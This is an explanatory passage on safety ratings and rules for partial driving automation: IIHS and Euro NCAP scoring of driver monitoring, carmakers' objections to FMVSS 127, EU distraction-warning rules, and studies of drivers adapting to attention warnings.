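Safety ratings can reward designs that the law does not require. In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards that keep drivers involved in partial automation. It looks for monitoring of both gaze and hands, warnings that escalate quickly, and a procedure for slowing the car if the driver does not respond. It also checks that drivers must start or confirm lane changes, and that the system is unavailable if the driver has switched off emergency braking or is not wearing a seat belt.

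IIHS published its first results in March 2024.

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |
| Poor | The other 11, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD |

The IIHS ratings describe a system's safeguards and do not measure crashes, and a car with a poor rating may still steer and brake very well. IIHS marks a system down for changing lanes without the driver's agreement, while the newer rules under UN Regulation 171 allow it. Asking for agreement makes the driver look at the situation before the car acts, which directly addresses the pattern in which the machine decides and the driver checks. However, a driver may still approve every request out of habit.

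Euro NCAP scores driver engagement, vehicle assistance and safety backup out of 100 each. Safety backup includes emergency braking and what the car does if the driver stops responding. To prevent a capable system from making up for poor engagement, Euro NCAP adds only the lower of the engagement and assistance scores to the backup score. In the first results, in 2020, the Tesla Model 3 scored 36 for engagement, 87 for assistance and 95 for backup. Its total was 36 + 95 = 131, which earned a "moderate" grade.

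Under this method, improving the automation alone does not raise the grade once engagement is the lower score, which reflects Wiener and Curry's warning about intermediate reliability. The high backup score shows that a car can be poor at keeping its driver attentive but good at limiting the consequences of inattention.

### Industry objections and the effect of stricter monitoring

Carmakers object that stricter rules will produce nuisance warnings and unnecessary braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, challenged FMVSS 127 in court in January 2025. It argued that cars could not reliably avoid collisions at speeds up to 62 mph with available technology, and that trying to would make them brake unexpectedly. This concern, which also led Ford to set its speed cut-off, has some basis. But the standard includes tests for false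 braking, and manufacturers had more than five years to prepare.

The dispute over cost is mostly about how much new hardware cars need. NHTSA estimated that the standard would cost about $23 per vehicle and save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers expected many models to need more expensive changes. In the EU, driver monitoring should add little to the cost of a new car, because all new cars since July 2026 have had to warn distracted drivers even when no automation is on. Above 50 km/h, that warning must come after 3.5 seconds of looking down, sooner than the 5 seconds Regulation 171 allows.

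Stricter monitoring changes where drivers look. On the Swedish test track, drivers who got reminders watched the road more, but more than a quarter of them still crashed.

Drivers can also adapt to the warnings. IIHS researchers recorded 14 people driving Teslas with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles, and the cars issued 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%, partly because drivers had learned to answer the first warning quickly and return to what they were doing. The monitor in the study relied on steering-wheel force. A camera that added up glances might have worked better, but no crash study has yet shown that it does.

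The objection that drivers will switch off an annoying system applies more to some features than others. When IIHS researchers checked 983 cars at dealers for servicing, they found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of those that had it, but lane-keeping or lane-departure warnings in only 51%. Drivers seem willing to leave emergency braking on because it rarely intervenes. Making hands-free driving unavailable while emergency braking is off gives the few drivers who switch it off a reason to switch it back on.
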